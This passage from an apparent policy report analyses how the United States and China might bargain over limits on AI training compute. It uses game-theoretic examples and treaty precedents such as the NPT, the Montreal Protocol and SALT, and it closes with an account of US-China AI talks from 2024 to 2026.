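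*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other states, suggests several remedies. The parties could proceed in small, reversible steps, with China halting its most advanced work but keeping the means to restart it. They could also put valuable resources in escrow, which a party would forfeit by breaking the deal. In the running example, if the follower would not respond to a missed payment by racing, the leader would save 10 by ceasing to pay, so the deposit would have to be worth as much as all the future payments. The essay concedes that such tools may fail late in the race, when a country with extremely advanced AI could break its promises with few consequences. Other states that foresee this may refuse a deal from the start.

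### Technology in exchange for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examine a different deal, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. With AI, the laggard might accept a low compute threshold and receive medical models or better methods for running existing systems. The leader may continue its frontier work, so the pact removes a competitor from the race without necessarily slowing the leader.

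Stafford and Trager find that a deal to share technology can hold where a promise of cash would not. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stop racing, and the gap between them grows by a year every year. Once the gap reaches five years, the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. A laggard four years behind foresees this and resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay at four years either, and the same reasoning rules out payment at three years, two and one. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

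Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why. In a race, the laggard gets 1 from ordinary discoveries, plus a chance *p* of a prize worth 10, and *p* is smaller the further behind it is. Under a pact to share technology instead of racing, it gets 4. The leader loses 1.5 by sharing, while in a race it loses 0.5 to accidents and has the same chance *p* of losing another 10. Both sides therefore do better under the pact only if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3.

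| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's payoff from racing | Leader's loss from a race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.5 | 1.0 | Leader will not share; they race |
| 20 per cent | 3.0 | 2.5 | Both accept the pact |
| 40 per cent | 5.0 | 4.5 | Laggard will not stop; they race |

The pact works when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 30 per cent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also expects the incentives to sign to depend heavily on the gap between leader and laggard, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody knows whether a seven-month gap puts the laggard's chance in that range, because that depends on how each government rates its chances.

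Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect monitoring. In the example, if secret research reduces the laggard's payoff by 2 but gives it a 10 per cent chance of the prize, worth 1 on average, cheating yields 4 + 1 − 2, or 3. The laggard gets 4 by complying, so it has no reason to cheat even without inspectors. If the chance of the prize were 30 per cent, cheating would yield 5. To deter it, inspectors would then need at least a one in three chance of catching the laggard, assuming that being caught would reduce its payoff by 3. The laggard can monitor the leader by checking whether useful technology keeps arriving, even though it cannot see everything the leader discovers.

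Sharing technology can backfire if it helps the laggard catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader. Sharing that closes the gap could therefore cause the deployment it was meant to prevent. A sharing agreement depends on keeping useful technology separate from dangerous technology, which is hard with AI because the same chips and methods are often used for both.

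### Chips, model access and joint projects

Proposals to give other countries some of what AI produces are usually called *benefit sharing*. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and profits. Many advocates want benefit sharing to support development or national independence. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading country could make the benefits conditional on following safety rules, and that a country that is behind would have less reason to race if it had less to lose by coming second.

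The form of payment affects which side carries the risk. The table sets out what would probably happen if the agreement failed.

| Payment | Can the leader take it back? | What the follower keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future payments | Savings it can spend on research |
| Chips | No, unless the hardware can be disabled remotely | More compute for a race |
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, at any time | Little beyond what it has learned |
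| Copies of older or specialised models | No | Models it can study and modify |
| A vote in a joint project | Depends on the project's rules | Knowledge gained by its staff |

A payment that the leader can easily withdraw protects the leader, but the follower cannot rely on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which has planned around promised benefits could be worse off if the benefits stopped than if they had never begun. The leader could also threaten to withdraw them to win unrelated concessions. Paying in chips is risky for the leader instead, because it could defeat the limit that the payment was meant to secure. Gan's follower catches up much sooner when it has as much compute as the leader. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering compute that can only run existing models, or hardware that permits only small training runs.

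The essay also distinguishes benefit sharing from *power sharing*, which gives the other state enough technology or control to change the balance of power between the two. It argues that the United States might have to share power to persuade China to abandon its most advanced work, because China could otherwise be left with nothing if the United States broke its promise. One way to share power would be a joint project that gave China real voting rights.

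Most current proposals are aimed at states that are further behind. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members of a US-led coalition would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous systems and receive benefits in return. Belfield would likewise reward states with access to chips if their regulation is certified. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) argue that existing institutions have no systematic way to share AI's benefits. Actual offers have been small. Dennis and colleagues cite an American partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024, which would buy about 3,200 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

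### Export controls and the price of a deal

A leader can also improve its position by lowering the follower's no-agreement payoff, as chip export controls do. In the running example, suppose the controls reduce that payoff from 1 to 0 while the leader's stays at 1. Under the Nash solution, the leader's share rises from 3 to 3.5 and the follower's falls to 2.5. The leader then needs to pay only 0.5 instead of 1 for a freeze, even if the agreement lifts the controls on the day it takes effect.

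Controls are less useful if they also hurt the leader, for example through lost sales for its chip makers. If they lower the leader's no-agreement payoff by 0.5, its share is only 3.25. If they lower both sides' no-agreement payoffs equally, the leader gains nothing in the bargain. Their effect may also fade as the follower learns to make its own chips, and a follower that expects this has a reason to delay an agreement.

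The leader cannot withhold chips to put pressure on the follower while also offering those chips in return for an agreement. After a sale, it can refuse new deliveries but cannot easily recall chips already installed. Monitored cloud access would let the follower use the same chips while giving the leader more control, though the follower might see this as another way for the leader to cut it off.

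### Linking compute to trade and minerals

*Issue linkage* means settling several disputes in one package. It helps when the countries care about different things. Suppose the leader could make a trade concession that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the follower's by 1.5. Adding this to a freeze would give each country a payoff of 3.5, which is more than any even split of the compute deal alone. The United States controls much of the supply of advanced AI chips, and China processes most of the world's rare earths, so each could relax a restriction that hurts the other.

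Each added issue also gives someone another way to block the deal. If three disputes each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being settled, a package that needs all three settled has a 51 per cent chance. Farmers, mining companies and trade ministries may hold up a compute limit over matters unrelated to AI. Governments may also impose new restrictions before the talks so they can offer to remove them. Once the package is in force, a tariff dispute could end the compute limit too, although the loss of trade would be an extra penalty for cheating.

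*Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) predicts that a "grand bargain" between the two countries would be hard to reach and harder to sustain. It also points out that poorer states could lose out, because the two rivals offer them technology partly to win political support and would have less reason to do so if tensions fell. These states might therefore need their own share of the benefits before they welcomed the deal.

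### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, all members promised in Article IV "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

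Linking issues nearly stopped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a simple text, but India, Sweden and other non-aligned states wanted to tie it to disarmament. Some proposed that it take effect only once there was a complete ban on nuclear tests. Mexico suggested a compromise that required all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament. This vague promise made the treaty possible but did not settle what the nuclear powers owed in return, and India never joined.

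The NPT's success is only partial evidence that offering technology persuades states to forgo nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today (2018) called North Korea's 2003 withdrawal unique in the treaty's history, but the states that joined were often those with the least desire for a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three built one. States also faced other pressures. According to the history site Bunk, after India's 1974 test the United States repeated its security guarantees to allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. Exporters also drew up a list of items they would sell only under international safeguards.

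Technology offered in return for restraint sometimes helped weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Kroenig (2009) argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that sensitive nuclear assistance has contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Journal Article on U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* summarises the historian Jayita Sarkar's argument that American help with reactors and space programmes was meant to divert India, West Germany, Israel and Egypt from building weapons. India and Israel now have nuclear weapons, although the help may still have slowed them down.

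The type of technology seems to affect whether states share it. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* describes how the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s, though it did share complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. A leader in AI might similarly find it easier to share simple safety methods than tools that reveal how its models work.

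Payments also work better before a programme matures. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) considered offering states inducements not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which can supply either a reactor or a bomb. It thought this could work for newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but probably not for Japan and South Korea, whose programmes were mature. It also warned of *moral hazard*, since paying states to give something up can encourage others to start it. In AI, China is much closer to the mature programmes than to the newcomers. Access to AI might persuade a state without frontier laboratories never to build one, but it is unlikely to persuade China to close its own.

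### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined payments with trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made staying outside less attractive as more countries joined. Without them, a country could have avoided the costs of joining and still enjoyed a healthier ozone layer.

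Suppose a country saves 2 by staying out and loses 0.1 for every member that stops trading with it. It will stay out while there are fewer than 20 members and join once there are more. Both low and high membership can therefore last, and the problem is getting past 20 members. The Montreal Protocol helped by coming into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so a state that joined early did not risk having to act almost alone.

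The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still declined to join because the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals would cost more. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the additional costs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's executive committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, which gave recipients some assurance that donors could not run it alone.

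The protocol also had a way to change its limits without a new treaty. If members failed to reach consensus, a special majority could tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change bound every member, including those that had voted against it. After 1990, that majority had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each state could decline to ratify. A compute treaty could use the same division, with a quick procedure for lowering an agreed threshold and a slower one for regulating something new.

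The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues contains similar trade measures, including export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, along with sanctions and visa bans. These could work on states that have to import chips, but would have much less effect on the United States or China, each of which could retaliate. The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. No country expected an advantage in refrigerants to make it militarily dominant, industry could develop substitutes at a moderate cost, and by Barrett's account the United States would have gained from cutting its own emissions even if no other country had done so.

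### A fee on cooperation between laboratories

Firms could also pay each other to change the incentives to race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary regulator that would pair laboratories to share computing power, data and research. The regulator would charge a fee for each match and spend the money on *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The fee is "Pigouvian", after the economist Arthur Pigou, because it equals the harm the deal does to others by speeding up AI.

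Kapelko builds on a model with a "Suicide Region", a range of conditions in which laboratories race even though they can expect a loss after allowing for the risk. This region shrinks as the fund pays for more safety research, and eventually disappears. Laboratories join as long as the regulator's fee is less than both their gain from cooperating and the cost of finding and negotiating with a partner themselves. Two laboratories that met through the regulator might deal directly next time to avoid the fee. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from later deals to prevent this, especially since there are so few frontier laboratories.

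The fee itself may be the weakest part of the plan. Let *V* be the combined value of the two laboratories and *D* the damage from a catastrophe. If cooperation raises their value by a fraction *g*, they gain *gV* together. Kapelko's fee is:

λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2*g*/μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research progresses, τ is the time left before deployment, and μ is the growth rate of the laboratories' value. The fraction *g* appears in both the gain and the fee, so it makes no difference to whether the deal is worthwhile. The laboratories will pay only if:

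*D* < μ*V*/(2λe^(−λτ))

For example, if λ is 0.2, τ is five years and μ is 10 per cent a year, *D* must be less than about 68 per cent of *V*. Two laboratories worth $1 trillion each would pay the full fee only if a catastrophe would cost less than about $1.4 trillion. If it would cost more, they would refuse and the fund would receive nothing. They would accept a lower fee, but it would not cover the harm from the faster race that the regulator was helping to create.

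The money must also go to research that improves safety without making AI more capable. Kapelko acknowledges that much alignment research does both, and shows that making more matches cannot make the scheme work if too much of the fund goes to research that speeds up the race. The regulator would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of research apart before it arranged its first deal.

### Antitrust limits

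Firms could instead agree to pool their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the danger. In its main calibration, removing the contest for leadership closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between racing and coordination. The figure falls to 39 per cent if each laboratory already takes full account of the shared danger, and both figures are lower under other assumptions. Pooling profits could therefore slow the race considerably. But it would also give firms less reason to offer customers better products or lower prices, so competition authorities would object.

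Antitrust law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this justification. If AI laboratories agreed to train smaller models, customers who wanted better ones could bring a similar challenge.

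*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues for treating agreements on the pace of research and on safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Joint research is legally safer. Since 1984, US law has required courts to weigh the benefits of such ventures against their harm to competition, and has limited the damages that partners face if they notify the authorities. This might protect part of Kapelko's scheme, but probably not a private cap on training. Firms would run much less risk if governments imposed the cap by law, because each firm would then be obeying a regulation and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

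## Interim deals, review clauses and limits on the cost of failure

Payments change the value of a freeze or equal ceilings. Governments that still cannot agree on either can leave the dispute unresolved and try to limit the harm it does. They can sign a short-term deal, or agree in advance on a fallback that is better than a race and applies if their demands conflict.

### Short agreements

In the running example, a country gains 2 more a year under its preferred rule than under the other. At a discount rate of 0.1, that advantage is worth 20 if the rule is permanent but only 7.9 if it lasts five years. In Fearon's formula, the average delay grows with the gap between the better and worse deals, so countries should hold out for less time when a deal is short.

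The table assumes that when a deal expires, the countries go back to racing and begin a new contest with the same payoffs.

| Length of each deal | Value of winning the contest | Average delay before each deal | Share of time spent racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 11 months | 49% |
| 2 years | 3.6 | 22 months | 48% |
| 5 years | 7.9 | 3.9 years | 44% |
| 10 years | 12.6 | 6.3 years | 39% |
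| Permanent | 20 | 10 years | Only before the deal |

Short deals bring in the first limits sooner, but those limits then expire. Each country's expected payoff is 20 whatever the length of the deal, because the countries lose in renewal talks what they gained by agreeing sooner. If racing also carries a 10 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe before a first five-year deal is about 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before a permanent one. With successive five-year deals, the cumulative risk reaches 31 per cent by the end of the third round of talks.

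A short deal therefore helps mainly if it makes the renewal talks easier. Inspectors could use the time to show that they can count chips reliably, or the country that is behind could catch up enough that a freeze no longer favours anyone. But each country also has a reason to strengthen its position before those talks, for example by building chip factories that the deal does not cover.

The countries could avoid racing between deals by keeping the old terms in force until they agree on new ones. But the country that prefers the old terms would then have no reason to sign anything else. If both foresee this, the five-year deal is permanent in practice, and they will fight over it for as long as they would over a permanent one. Negotiators could look for a compromise, such as a freeze that continues after its expiry date but lets the follower add some chips each year until they agree on a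 replacement.

### Why expiry makes cheating more tempting

A country that breaks a permanent deal loses all the later years of cooperation. In a five-year deal it can lose at most five years, and that loss shrinks every month. In the earlier example of a permanent deal, inspectors had 27 months to catch cheating by the country with the worse terms. Under a five-year deal with nothing to follow, they would have about 10 months at the start and 5 months at the halfway point. In the final weeks, no inspector could catch cheating fast enough to deter it. The other country can foresee this, so it has a reason to break the deal first, and the same reasoning can undermine the deal from its first day.

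The prospect of another deal removes most of this problem. If a country caught cheating would lose the next deal, worth 20 to it, and have to race forever instead, worth 10, inspectors again have 27 months. Expiry weakens enforcement only to the extent that the parties doubt another deal will follow. An election just before expiry could create that doubt even if both governments had kept their word.

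An early review may still be worthwhile. In Gan's main example, countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring after month 18.9. A review at month 12 would let them cap chip growth or find cheaper inspections while the pause still held.

### SALT I and the Vladivostok accord

In May 1972, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings for a longer treaty.

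| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total under the freeze | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Ceiling on missile launchers and heavy bombers, 1974 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Of these, missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 1,320 | 1,320 |

(Under the freeze, each side could add some submarine launchers if it retired older missiles.)

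The freeze left the Soviet Union with 38 per cent more launchers. The Nixon administration could accept this because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, and the agreement limited neither. The Soviet Union was also still adding missiles, while the United States was not.

Many senators disliked the unequal numbers. Congress approved the agreement but, through an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, asked that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The amendment gave American negotiators a believable reason to insist on equality, as a legislature does in Putnam's two-level game. At Vladivostok the Soviet Union accepted equal totals and stopped insisting that American aircraft based in Europe count towards them. The new ceilings were close to what each side already had, so equality required much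 smaller concessions than it would with today's chip stocks.

The interim deal limited launchers while the two sides negotiated, and they agreed on the outline of a treaty with equal limits in two and a half years. They then disputed whether to count cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, and did not sign SALT II until June 1979. The interim agreement had expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing it. This spared them a rush to build launchers, but it may have made the remaining disputes less urgent. The Senate never voted on SALT II, although both sides kept roughly to its limits until the mid-1980s.

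The freeze did much less to limit the weapons themselves. The United States replaced single-warhead missiles with ones carrying three or about ten warheads, and the Soviet Union followed. A freeze on chips could similarly push developers to get more out of each chip. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a training run five years later would need only 1/243 of the compute to reach the same capability.

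SALT I is encouraging evidence for an interim deal, but both sides already had enough missiles to destroy each other, so a gap of a few hundred mattered less than a gap in compute might in a race to build superintelligence. The side that is behind in AI could reasonably fear that a five-year freeze would decide the outcome.

### The Paris Agreement's renewable pledges

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own emissions target and submits a new one every five years, which is expected to go further than the last. A collective review, first completed in 2023, compares the targets with the agreed temperature goals. Countries must submit targets and report on them, but are not legally bound to meet them.

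This design avoids most of the bargaining problem, because governments do not have to agree on how to divide the cuts. It also avoids a sudden lapse, because the treaty does not expire and a late pledge by one country does not release the others. Nearly every state joined, but the pledges have so far added up to much less than the temperature goals require, and most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest ones. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

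Governments could make similar pledges about training compute. A country might announce the largest training run it would allow and revise the figure every two years. Countries would probably pledge something close to what they had already planned. In climate policy, a modest cut by one country still does some good if others fall short, but a pledge to stop at 10²⁵ FLOP could look like surrender if a rival went on to 10²⁷. Paris-style pledges are therefore better suited to reporting planned runs or funding safety research than to capping compute.

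### Thresholds that a technical body can revise

A treaty's numerical limits can change while it remains in force. The Montreal Protocol lets a special majority tighten its schedules. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date and gives a technical body the job of changing its thresholds. That body can test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds are still low enough.

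The United States and China would control the treaty's technical body through their Executive Council, which appoints the body's head for four years, can renew the term once and can dismiss the head at any time. Council members also fund the body's regular budget. All parties attend a review conference every three years and may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore their recommendations and can amend the treaty without the other parties' votes. The technical body could supply evidence and act quickly in an emergency, but it would have too little independence to settle a dispute between the two countries.

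The head's emergency changes lapse unless the Council approves them, so a deadlock would restore the old threshold, which allows stronger models as algorithms improve. Negotiators could reverse this default by making the threshold fall by two thirds each year unless the Council voted to keep it. That rate would match a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. A government that wanted stricter limits could then wait for the threshold to fall, because its rival would need its consent to loosen the limits.

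A state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This would help enforcement if other members could make the state comply. It would also make the initial terms matter more, so Fearon's model would predict a long standoff over them. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a staged path to the full treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited reports on hardware, then exchange yearly confidential disclosures and give notice of major training runs. Neither government has much reason to hold out over those steps, since they do not set how many chips each may own.

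### Keeping the demands but changing the fallback

The countries can also keep demanding incompatible rules but agree in advance that a clash will not lead to an unrestricted race. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea, called a *safe Pareto improvement*, in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game without knowing how the representatives will play. For example, two countries that might fight over territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have in a war.

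*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a general definition of a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the parties' strategies that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and makes some party better off in at least one case. The definition doesn't require anyone to know how likely each outcome is.

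In the freeze example, suppose the countries agree that if their demands clash, both will stop training runs above a certain size but neither will limit its chips. This fallback is worth 2 to each, while racing is worth 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each country demands its favourite rule three quarters of the time:

| What the two countries demand | Chance | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the fallback |
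|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand a freeze | 3 in 16 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Both demand equal ceilings | 3 in 16 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Their demands clash | 10 in 16 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Average | | 1.75, 1.75 | 2.375, 2.375 |

Neither country loses in any row, so both should accept the fallback even if each expects the other to give way. But a leader confident of getting a freeze would reject a coin toss, because it expects 4 from the talks and only 3 from the toss.

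The improvement is safe only if the fallback does not change what the countries demand. But once a clash is worth 2, giving way is never better than insisting. If both always insist, every round ends in the fallback and each gets 2. That is still better than the original average, but a leader that would have won a freeze gets 2 points less. The countries must therefore commit to making the demands they would have made if a clash still meant a race. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which builds on Oesterheld and Conitzer's work, calls a claim that links the results of two games in this way an *outcome correspondence*.

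### Improvements that preserve incentives

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to keep the parties' demands the same by preserving their incentives. The parties first bind themselves to turn each result of a symbolic game into real actions and payments. They then play the game, perhaps by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper. For each player, the new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This preserves the player's preferences over gambles, so the player has no reason to behave differently.

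In one of their examples, two players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome. If the players agree to use this option and share the gain, they can halve every payoff and then add 2.5 to each. Both daring then gives each player −2 instead of −9, and no outcome gets worse for either player.

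The freeze example has no improvement of this kind, even if the countries can pay each other. A freeze and equal ceilings each give the highest possible total of 6, so any improvement must leave the payoffs of 4 and 2 unchanged. A rule that multiplies payoffs by one number and adds another can do this only if it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 1 from racing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outside money could solve this problem. The countries would sell a security and promise that, if they clashed, they would still carry out one of the two agreements and pay 4 of its total value of 6 to the security's holder. Each would be left with 1, the same as if they had raced. An investor who put the chance of a clash at 62.5 per cent would pay up to 2.5 for the security. If the countries split that sum, each would expect 3 in total instead of 1.75. The scheme works only if the payoffs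 can be transferred as money and the investor cannot influence the talks. Neither government seems likely to sell a security that pays out when its own diplomacy fails.

### A guaranteed minimum

There may be many possible fallbacks, and the countries may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, and it is another case of Torges's regress. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for parties that bargain through computer programs able to read each other's code.

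Each party submits a program containing its ordinary demands and a rule for renegotiation. The programs first compute the result of both parties' ordinary demands. If that result is inefficient, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and the list can depend on the other program's rule. If the lists overlap, a procedure fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the original result stands.

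In the freeze example, each country can safely list every outcome that gives its rival exactly 2, the rival's payoff from its least preferred efficient agreement. The leader lists outcomes from (2, 2) to (4, 2), and the follower lists outcomes from (2, 2) to (2, 4). The lists overlap at (2, 2), so each country gets at least 2 without the two agreeing on what is fair.

Each country is willing to include these outcomes because it loses nothing by doing so. The leader gets at least 2, and the follower gets no more than it would by giving way completely, so it has no new reason to bargain harder. If the leader also offered outcomes worth 3 to the follower, the follower might remove the leader's favourite outcomes from its own list. A cautious leader would therefore stop at outcomes worth 2 to the follower.

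DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party finds a program with this guarantee at least as good as one without it. Every party therefore gets at least the payoff from the efficient agreement it likes least. They also show that the same assumptions can't guarantee more than this. A country may still hold out for a fallback that is very favourable to itself if it expects its rival to accept.

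The guarantee gives each side only as much as it would get from the available efficient deal that is worst for it. If the leader could also propose an efficient agreement worth 5 to itself and 1 to the follower, the follower's guaranteed payoff would fall to 1, no better than a race. A principle that ruled out extreme proposals at the start of the talks would therefore raise the guaranteed minimum, even if it did not determine which of the remaining options to adopt.

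### What states and firms can use today

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time and can read each other's programs. Each party must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the result, adds that every commitment must be fully credible.

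| Condition | States and firms today | AI negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a fallback before talks fail | Yes, in a treaty or contract | Yes, if their owners allow it |
| Make commitments that depend on the other's | Partly, through laws and contracts | Possibly, by writing them into a program |
| Read how the other will decide | No | Only with better tools than exist now |
| Commit at the same time, without seeing the other's choice | For a single sealed offer, but not for a whole policy | Possible in principle |
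| Know each other's payoffs | No | Not guaranteed |
| Keep demands unchanged when failure costs less | They can promise to, but nobody can check | Possible if others can verify the program |

States already make conditional commitments. Before the 2009 climate summit, the European Union offered to cut emissions by 30 per cent instead of 20 if other rich countries made comparable efforts. Many developing countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement include targets that depend on foreign finance. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate bills that take effect depending on the terms of other countries' bills. A compute law could work the same way, with a lower threshold that applied only while a rival's law was also in force.

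Such laws fall well short of readable programs. Outsiders can read a statute, but a later legislature can repeal it, and they can't read the instructions a president gives a negotiator. Firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce, but antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to limit training. Without a way to verify each other's reasoning, governments can use a fallback only as an ordinary treaty clause. For example, they might agree to extend a cap on single training runs for another year if talks on chip limits fail by a certain date. This could make failure less dangerous, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply, because either side might hold out longer if it feared failure less.

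Current AI systems do not meet the conditions either. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations unlike its training, so access to its code and weights would not reveal its bargaining strategy. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that future systems might make their commitments verifiable with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It lists the division of compute among stakeholders as one thing these systems might bargain over.

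That model no longer assumes that the parties commit at the same time. An AI system could make partial commitments as it learned more, or refuse to receive news of its rival's commitments so that the rival could not pressure it by moving first. If both refused such news, they could still lock in incompatible demands. The model still assumes that commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information. To make commitments fully credible, governments that handed compute talks to AI negotiators would have to give up their right to overrule the result, which no state seems likely to do soon.

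## How governments and firms have bargained over AI rules since 2024

A fallback clause is useful only to governments that are negotiating a limit, and the United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate one on training compute. Since 2024 their officials have talked about emergency channels, model testing and military AI, and firms have talked about pacing their own work. These talks still give some evidence about the obstacles to a compute agreement. A government that sees no gain from limits will not ask for them, one that fears cheating will ask how compliance would be checked, and one that dislikes the terms will propose others.

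### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Los Angeles Times reported that China's president, Xi Jinping, seemed serious about opening a channel for AI emergencies at a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May, the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed this danger as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

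Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that China tends to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also thinks that Chinese leaders cared less about artificial general intelligence than Americans did, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts this. He says that Chinese developers follow American work closely and complain that they lack compute. Both accounts of Chinese motives come from Americans, but if Remler is right, China may have played down the danger to get better terms, as a government in Fearon's war of attrition hides how much it fears the race.

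Export controls are already a limit on compute that one country imposes on the other. When the Chinese delegation brought them up, it was arguing about who should bear limits while denying the danger that might justify any.

In November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), a study of the agencies on both sides, described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI to date. They probably reached it easily because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a limit that required them to give something up.

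The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's term. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it but found little interest. Asia Society places more emphasis on staffing, saying that the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

American interest revived after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that many in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly discussed an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers favoured formal talks on AI governance, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

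After the summit, Trump said that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi, and stressed that Xi had acknowledged how well the United States was doing (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but a month later Washington had issued no parallel statement. Asia Society reads this as a sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. It could also mean that Beijing wanted the dialogue more.

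### The Washington summit, September 2026

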